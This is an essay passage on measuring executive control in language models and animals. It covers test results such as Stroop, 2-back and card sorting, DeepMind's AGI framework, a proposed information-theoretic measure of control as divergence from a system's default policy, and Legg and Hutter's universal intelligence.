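Researchers can tell a language model the rules of a test, but they have to turn most tests into text. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presented 13 psychological tests as text to 54 models that anyone can download, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. In the Stroop test, the model reads a colour word and a label that stands for the ink, and has to give the label. In the 2-back test, it reads a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier, so in G, V, g the third letter is a match.

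The table compares the models with people who took the original tests. In the flanker test, the task is to say which way the middle arrow in a row is pointing, and in the go/no-go test it is to respond to one colour and not to another. The last column is for the nine largest models, which each have at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

| Test | What the figure counts | People | All models | Largest models |
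|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5% | 37% | 9% |
| Flanker | Extra errors when the other arrows conflict | 6% | 13% | 16% |
| Go/no-go | Responses to the wrong colour | 21% | 25% | 0% |
| 2-back | False matches on ordinary letters | 7% | 33% | 42% |

The differences between people and the models as a group are large enough to rule out chance only on the Stroop and 2-back tests. In the Stroop test, the models answered with the word itself in 38% of the conflicting trials, compared with 4% for people. The largest models made this error much less often, but on average they did worse than the whole group at 2-back. The scores show no sign of a single capacity for control that grows with model size, though nine models are too few to establish a trend.

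The similarity to human tests is also partly superficial. A person fails at 2-back because she can't keep track of the letters, but Hou and colleagues left all the letters in view. Earlier research they cite found that models may fail because they misunderstand the task. Digit-span results show how much the change of format matters. Models repeated 75% of nine-digit lists correctly, compared with 33% for people, probably because the models could copy the digits. But they correctly reversed only 61% of three-digit lists, compared with 96% for people.

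Psychologists infer inhibition and working memory in people from patterns in their test scores. Hou and colleagues looked for similar patterns in AI models by testing whether a model's scores on some tests in a group, such as working memory, helped predict its other scores in that group. They helped very little, and about 15% of random groupings of the tests did at least as well. A model's score on one inhibition test therefore may not predict its scores on others, though this doesn't show that models lack these abilities.

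*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tests a different kind of conflict by giving a familiar word a new meaning, for instance in the rules of a game or a glossary. In four models with one to two billion parameters, the usual meaning interfered in 71% to 95% of cases. This is closer to the human Stroop effect in one way, because the interference comes from something the model learned long before the test.

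For commercial models the best recent evidence is Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which came out in 2025. One test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to discover the rule. She matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether she was right. After five correct answers in a row the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is

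5 / (number of guesses taken to complete it)

A player who makes two mistakes before finding the new rule and then gets five right scores 5/7, or 0.71. Eleven people averaged 0.78, equivalent to about 6.4 guesses per rule.

The best models matched or beat these people when the cards were described in text. They generally did worse with pictures, though card sorting was still their best test. When the weaker models were given pictures, they made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They either drifted away from it or went back to a rule they had already seen was wrong, much as young children go on sorting by colour.

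### Failing to see the test, and having read it

In clinical screening, poor vision can be mistaken for poor executive control. In *Age against the machine* (*BMJ*, December 2024), Roy Dayan, Benjamin Uliel and Gal Koplewitz gave chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a ten-minute test that doctors use to look for early dementia. A score of 26 or more out of 30 counts as normal. GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. All of them did badly on the visual and executive section, which includes drawing a clock and joining numbers and letters in alternating order.

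Those models are long out of date, but such scores are still hard to interpret. Doctors chose the cut-off by comparing healthy people with patients, so a score of 25 has no medical meaning for a program. A system that can't draw a line between two circles will fail the joining task however well it alternates between numbers and letters. The test also adds a point for people with twelve years of education or less, to adjust for schooling.

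Haznitrama and colleagues can separate perception from executive control more directly because they gave the same tests as text, as pictures and as both. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. Adding text to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained nothing the picture didn't show. They conclude that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 sometimes misread the picture. Haznitrama and colleagues separately counted clear misreadings, such as naming a box that doesn't exist, and the best models made few of them. But a model that reopens an empty box may also have misread which box was empty.

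People have trouble with unfamiliar formats too. On a reasoning test that asks for the missing item in a pattern, people got 81% right with pictures but about 43% with strings of symbols. GPT-5 got 54% on the multiple-choice version with symbols. Without the human scores, a researcher might have criticised GPT-5 for missing nearly half the questions, which would be anthropofabulation.

The opposite danger is that a model passes because it has read about the test. Stroop tests and card-sorting tests have been in textbooks for decades, and Hou and colleagues did not check whether their materials were in the models' training data. Someone who has read about the Wisconsin card-sorting test knows that the rule will change without warning, which the player is supposed to find out during the test, whereas knowing about the Stroop effect doesn't free a person from it. Using new cards doesn't remove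 this advantage. A pheasant has to know about glass before the cylinder can test its inhibition, but a player who already expects the rule to change is taking a somewhat different test from one who doesn't.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind, the AI company, proposed a more systematic way to compare AI systems with people in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, by which they roughly mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of people. They divide these abilities into ten groups, one of which is executive functions, defined as "abilities that facilitate goal-directed behavior". Their appendix lists six:

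- **Goal setting and maintenance:** setting goals and keeping to them, so that they organise action.
- **Planning:** working out a sequence of future actions that will achieve a goal.
- **Inhibitory control:** changing, withholding or suppressing a learned or habitual response in favour of one that suits the goal.
- **Cognitive flexibility:** switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking.
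- **Conflict resolution:** choosing an action when information, goals or possible responses conflict.
- **Working memory:** manipulating information internally for the sake of a goal, such as rotating an image in one's mind.

Burnell and colleagues define executive functions more broadly than the three components psychologists usually test, but they leave out some abilities that psychologists often include. They classify ignoring distractions as attention, and changing strategy after a mistake as metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. They say that both are sometimes considered executive functions, so a system's executive score depends partly on where they drew the boundaries.

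Executive-function tests score what a system can do, not how it does it, so they can treat very different systems alike. But two of the abilities they test are defined partly by how the system works. Inhibitory control requires a habitual response to suppress, and working memory requires the system to manipulate information internally. A test that records only answers can't show that a system meets either requirement. For example, Block's lookup machine would get an excellent score for working memory without manipulating any information.

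To score a system, researchers would give it and a large sample of people the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, and calculate the percentage of people it beats. The tests should vary in format and be private, so systems can't have seen the answers. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems and don't report scores for real ones. They say existing tests are not good enough and executive functions are among the areas that need new ones.

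Google held a competition on Kaggle, a website for data scientists. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the announcement of 17 March, invited people to design tests of executive functions, learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and try them on leading models. Entries closed on 16 April, and results were due on 1 June. The two best entries in each area would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall would win a further $25,000 each.

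### A baseline of schooled adults

The people in the sample should be adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school degree, and otherwise representative of the population. Burnell and colleagues specify this because they want to know how a system will perform in real situations, which require knowledge and abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood and usually improve with formal education.

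This choice is sensible if the system will do the work of educated adults. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar standard, defining artificial general intelligence as matching "a well-educated adult". It adapts tests designed for people, weights ten areas equally, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Both standards help researchers judge whether a system could replace such a person. Even for that purpose, Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, researchers still have to show that their ten groups of abilities predict performance in real tasks.

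The meaning of a score also depends on the people used as the baseline. Suppose a system gets 16 out of 20 on a card-sorting test. If 30% of adults with an upper secondary education and 80% of adults without one get fewer than 16, the same score puts the system in the 30th percentile of the first group and the 80th percentile of the second. These figures are invented, but children who had never been to school did much worse at card sorting than children who had, though they were not obviously less able to control themselves in daily life.

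Comparing a system with people would not show how much control it exercises, even if the sample represented all of humanity. The nine largest models that Hou and colleagues tested never responded to the wrong colour in the go/no-go test, while people did so 21% of the time. DeepMind's method would rank these models above nearly everyone. But people have to answer quickly, and they find it hard to hold back once they are used to pressing a key. The models had no deadline and no key to press, so they may have had no urge to resist.

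## Defining executive control without the human mind as the model

We could learn more from a language model's go/no-go score if we also knew what the model does when nobody has told it which colour to ignore. When it doesn't respond to that colour, something held the response back only if it would otherwise have responded. This suggests defining executive control, without mentioning people, as what makes behaviour follow a current goal where the default policy would not. The default policy is what a system would do in a situation if no current goal or instruction overrode its habits.

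Psychologists already define control in much the same way. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, describe it as the set of mechanisms a system needs to pursue a goal, especially against distraction or strong competing responses such as habits. But most tests of control rely on an assumed default response. Shenhav and colleagues note that people shown a colour word in conflicting ink, without instructions, invariably read the word. The Stroop test relies on everyone who takes it having this habit.

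### Distance from the default

Information theory offers a way to measure control without that assumption. Let q(a | s) be the probability that a system takes action a in situation s by default, and p(a | s) the probability once it has the goal. The distance between the two policies is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a | s) log₂ [p(a | s) / q(a | s)]

For each action, the logarithm is the number of times the goal doubles the action's probability, or halves it if the number is negative. The sum is the average of these numbers, weighted by how often the system takes each action when it has the goal. Mathematicians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when the goal doesn't change the probability of any action.

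Zénon, Solopchuk and Pezzulo (2019), in *An information-theoretic perspective on the costs of cognition*, used the same idea to explain why some thinking is demanding. They suggested that the demand of a task depends on how much information a person needs to update her prior knowledge to solve it, so unfamiliar tasks are more demanding than familiar ones. *Information Theory and Cognition* describes the terms in their full account as linking the stimulus to a mental model, the model to the response, and any distracting context to the response. The formula above covers only the policy, so a tester can apply it without knowing what happens inside the system.

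In an invented example, two systems each name the ink colour 90% of the time when told to, and read the word the other 10%. Without the instruction, the first would name the ink 5% of the time and the second 50%. Their scores are

- 0.9 log₂ (0.9 / 0.05) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1 / 0.95) ≈ 3.4 bits for the first
- 0.9 log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.5 bits for the second

Both systems would have the same accuracy on the Stroop test, although only the first had a strong habit to overcome. A third system that names the ink color 90% of the time with or without the instruction would score 0.

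The formula measures how much control a system uses in one situation, not how much it is capable of, so the second system isn't necessarily worse at controlling itself. Even if it named the ink every time, it could score only 1 bit, because its default was already right half the time. To compare the two systems' capacities, a tester would need a task that opposes the second system's habits as strongly as the Stroop test opposes the first's.

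Divergence also doesn't measure whether a change helps or hurts. Suppose a system names the ink color 99.9% of the time by default, but only 90% of the time when an instruction confuses it. That change scores about 0.5 bits too. A change should count as control only if it serves the goal.

Work on bounded rationality, which studies how to choose well with limited resources, provides a way to check this. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* defines a bounded-rational policy as one that gets the best consequences it can within a limit on computation. *Decision, Inference, and Information* uses divergence from a prior policy as the limit and derives the best policy under it. Written with utilities instead of costs, the result is

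p(a) ∝ q(a) exp(β u(a))

so each action keeps its default probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on how useful the action is. If naming the ink has a utility of 1 and reading the word 0, the first system's odds of naming the ink rise from 1 to 19 to 9 to 1. That is a factor of 171, which makes β about 5.1. For the second system β is about 2.2, and for the confused one it is about −4.7. The sign of β shows whether the change served the goal.

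This is the noisy optimiser from the MEG measure, except that it starts from the system's default rather than from random choice. The creature that got the maximum MEG score by always walking east scores 0 here, because it would have gone east by default.

### The expected value of control

A system may be able to override its default and still not do it. Shenhav and colleagues treat the amount of control as something the brain chooses. They illustrate this with a small neural network that does the Stroop task. Strong connections run from the word to a spoken response, and the colour can win only if a control unit for the task "name the colour" strengthens its pathway. The unit's signal has an identity, which is the task it supports, and an intensity. On their theory, the brain picks the signal with the highest expected value:

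EVC(signal, state) = Σ_i Pr(outcome_i | signal, state) × Value(outcome_i) − Cost(signal)

The table shows an invented case in which an error earns no points and a correct answer earns either 10 points or 2.

| Intensity of control | Chance of naming the ink | Cost | EVC at 10 points | EVC at 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Low | 50% | 1 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 90% | 3 | 6.0 | −1.2 |
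| High | 95% | 6 | 3.5 | −4.1 |

Medium control is best for a reward of 10 points, but reading the word is best for 2 points, so a tester who offered 2 points might wrongly conclude that the system couldn't do anything else. In *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that people invested more control when it brought a larger reward and when the reward depended more on their performance, as the theory predicts.

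*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* summarises the theory as the claim that controlled processes achieve outcomes that habitual "default" processes could not, which is close to the definition by defaults. The theory's account of costs is harder to apply to nonhuman systems. Shenhav and colleagues assume that control has an intrinsic cost that rises with its intensity, and their evidence comes from people, who avoid mental effort and will even give up some reward to do so.

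Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, point out that theories of this kind assume the cost without explaining where it comes from. In the n-back test, people will give up money and even accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels. Otto and colleagues compare three explanations. Control may tie up shared resources that the brain could use for something else, it may require a lot of information to update the brain's expectations, or it may take energy to push the brain into states that are hard to reach. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

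Zénon and colleagues proposed the second explanation, in which the divergence itself would be what takes effort. *Transfer entropy predicts pupillary response and cognitive effort during a tracking task* gives it some support by relating a similar measure of information to people's pupil size. But the relation between information and effort can't be simple. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that people's choices best fit a model in which effort grows with the square of a policy's complexity, not in proportion to it. Otto and colleagues also cite evidence that people prefer updating the contents of their memory often to keeping them the same for longer, which is odd if updating is what takes effort.

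A definition that applies to any system should therefore separate the amount of control from the resources it takes. A typical language model does roughly the same arithmetic for each token whether it reads the word or names the ink, so control may take almost no extra computation unless the model first reasons at length. We can still calculate how far the model moves from its default, without assuming that it finds the task tiring. Otto and colleagues did something similar with small simulated networks, comparing their internal states before and after each letter of an n-back test. The divergence was larger for 2-back than for 1-back, because a 2-back network also has to keep track of a letter that doesn't matter yet.

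Shenhav and colleagues also assign the choice of control signal to a brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. A general definition can leave this out because language models have no such region. There is also still no consensus about what the region does in people, according to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (Vriens, Vassena and colleagues, 2025).

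### A battery built on each system's own defaults

Tests based on this definition would follow the same steps for a person, a raven or a language model, though the tasks would differ:

1. Record what the system does in many situations when nobody has set it a goal.
2. Choose situations in which the default would miss some goal, and set that goal. Check that the system can give the right response when no habit opposes it, and that it has taken up the goal, for instance by making the goal worthless and seeing whether the default returns, as in outcome devaluation.
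3. Vary the conflict, from situations in which the default would succeed half the time to ones in which it almost never would.
4. At each level, score how far the system moves from its default towards the goal.

The results for one system might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Success by default | Success with the goal | Control used | Most it could have used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.7 bits | 1.0 bits |
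| 20% | 90% | 1.7 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 5% | 90% | 3.4 bits | 4.3 bits |
| 1% | 50% | 2.3 bits | 6.6 bits |

Accuracy is the same in the second and third rows, but the system uses twice as much control in the third. In the last row, it gets only half the answers right, but the goal has raised its success rate from 1% to 50%.

The first step could change how we interpret some existing results, such as the ravens' perfect scores on the cylinder task. Those ravens already knew about transparent surfaces, and an animal with enough experience of them may go round them out of habit. Its perfect score would then not be evidence of control. A tester could check for such a habit by watching how the animal approaches transparent objects with no food behind them.

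If a system has no suitable habit, the tester can create one, as she does with the first rule in card sorting. She could train each species until it gives some response 95% of the time, and then reward a different response. The species would start from the same default, but their habits might differ in strength, as with moderately trained and overtrained rats. The tester would therefore also need to vary the amount of training.

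She would also need to vary how long the system must keep to the goal. The formula gives the same score whether the instruction came ten seconds ago or an hour ago, but keeping to a goal for an hour is a large part of what people mean by executive control.

### What the observer still supplies

The tester still decides what counts as success, but she doesn't have to choose goals that matter to people. She could even pick goals at random from all those that conflict with the system's defaults, although many of them would be hard to convey to a raven, for example.

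The default is hard to measure because there is no neutral way to leave a model without a goal. A model that receives a coloured word without a request may describe it or ask what the user wants. Commercial models also come with standing instructions from their makers. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, including any built-in tools, although they compare this to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. If we follow their advice, the standing instructions are part of the system's default.

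Developers also train models to follow instructions, so a model that names the ink because someone told it to may only be doing what it always does. It might score 3.4 bits if the default is what it would do without this particular instruction, but it scores 0 if the default is whatever its training makes it do given its full input, including the instruction. The same difficulty arises with a schooled child who adopts a stranger's rule. The first definition of the default seems better, because under the second no system could ever exercise control, but the formula doesn't specify which to use.

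Small errors in estimating the default rate can change the score a lot. Suppose a system never names the ink in 100 trials without instructions. Its true rate could easily be 0.1%, and might just possibly be 3%. If it names the ink 90% of the time when told to, it has used about 8.5 bits of control if the true rate is 0.1%, but only 4.1 if it is 3%. If the tester sets the rate at exactly zero, the score is infinite. With some language models, the tester can avoid this problem by reading the probability of each word directly from the program.

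A wrong theory of the default causes a similar problem, because any behaviour it fails to predict may look like control. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* makes this kind of criticism of research on human decisions, and disputes the behavioural evidence for one proposed control mechanism.

Some researchers use a default that ignores the situation. As *Resourceful Event-Predictive Inference* explains, averaging the divergence over the evidence a system receives can give mutual information, a measure of how much we can learn about one thing from another. Suppose a Stroop test combines four words and four inks at random. The responses of a system that always names the ink carry 2 bits of information about what it saw, since log₂ 4 = 2, and so do the responses of a system that always reads the word. A measure like this captures how closely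 a system responds to its surroundings, but it can't distinguish control from habit.

The average also depends on which situations are included. If only one word in five conflicts with its ink color, and the default is right for the rest, an average of 3.4 bits on the conflicting words becomes about 0.7 bits over the whole test.

Switching from bits to nats only multiplies every score by the same number. Deciding which responses to treat as the same matters more. If "blue" and "the ink is blue" count as different responses, an instruction to answer in one word will produce a large divergence even if the system names the same colour. The tester has to group responses by whether they achieve the goal, so her choice of goal also affects this part of the calculation.

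### Legg and Hutter's reference machine

A famous attempt to define intelligence without using people as the standard shows how much can depend on such choices. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, thought human intelligence tests unsuitable for machines, partly because they are "highly anthropocentric". (Legg later helped to write the DeepMind framework, which uses schooled adults as its baseline.) They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and rewards. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns a reward. Their measure is

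Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment with bounded rewards that a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, appealing to Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits those numbers equally well and gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, which Legg and Hutter take to show that people regard this preference as intelligent. The preference may well be sound,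 but this argument for it relies on the standard answer on tests designed for people. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

The length of a program also depends on which machine runs it, so the measure needs a reference machine. Suppose that on one machine environment A takes 3 bits to describe and environment B takes 10. One agent gets all the reward in A and none in B, and another does the reverse. If only these two environments count, the first agent scores 1/8 and the second 1/1,024. On a machine that has a short built-in command for B but not for A, the lengths could be swapped, and the second agent would then score 128 times as much as the first.

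For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because switching machines changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) explains that this guarantee is enough for predicting sequences, where a different machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. It isn't enough for measuring intelligence, because a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

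Leike objects that choosing a natural machine, for instance one that another machine can simulate with a short program, only moves the choice to the other machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, even though almost all environments take more.

The formula doesn't refer to human beings, and a computer could in principle approximate it for any agent, but the ranking still depends on a choice someone has to make.

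### Whether the human model is dispensable

The best argument for doing without the human model is that a tester can record and vary every choice she makes. She can publish her goals, her procedure for measuring defaults, her list of situations and her way of grouping responses, so that another researcher can repeat the test with different ones. If ravens use more control than pheasants under every plausible set of choices, the result doesn't depend on any one of them. If the order changes, that is worth knowing too. She never has to ask what a person would do, or what she would do herself. People are one more kind of system with defaults, such as reading words aloud. She could also take the situations from the system's own surroundings, in keeping with the proposal by Kroupin and colleagues for "inclusive" executive functions.

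Stating choices openly isn't always enough. Legg and Hutter's measure can be stated exactly for any reference machine, but its ranking of agents still changes with the machine, and nothing about an agent determines which machine to use. The battery has an advantage over their measure because a system's habits are facts about it that a tester can discover, even if she has some freedom in how she does so.

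However, someone might argue that identifying a goal already requires the intentional stance. A kettle stays cold by default but boils water nearly every time someone switches it on, so it scores several bits of control on the formula, although nobody thinks it has overcome a habit. To exclude the kettle, we have to say that an instruction sets a goal and a switch doesn't. But to say that an input has given a system a goal is to expect the system to do whatever would bring about the outcome, given the information it has about its situation, which is how Dennett's observer makes predictions. The tester could reply that the goal is only her own standard of success and that she attributes nothing to the system, but then she has no reason to exclude the kettle, which meets that standard.

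This argument seems right about the stance. The tester has to attribute a goal to the system before she can check the attribution by putting obstacles in the way. An empty kettle, for example, does nothing to find water. She can't infer the goal from the system's behaviour alone, because many combinations of goals and ways of planning would produce the same behaviour.

But taking the intentional stance doesn't mean using the human mind as the model. In the formula for p(a), rationality means only that a goal makes useful actions more likely than they would otherwise be. This is a much weaker standard than the likeness to ourselves that Stich described, and a system whose reasoning we couldn't follow might meet it. Our psychology is more likely to influence which goals we think of testing. We easily recognise that an English sentence has set a goal for a language model, but we might watch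 a wasp for a long time without noticing the signal that sets a goal for her.
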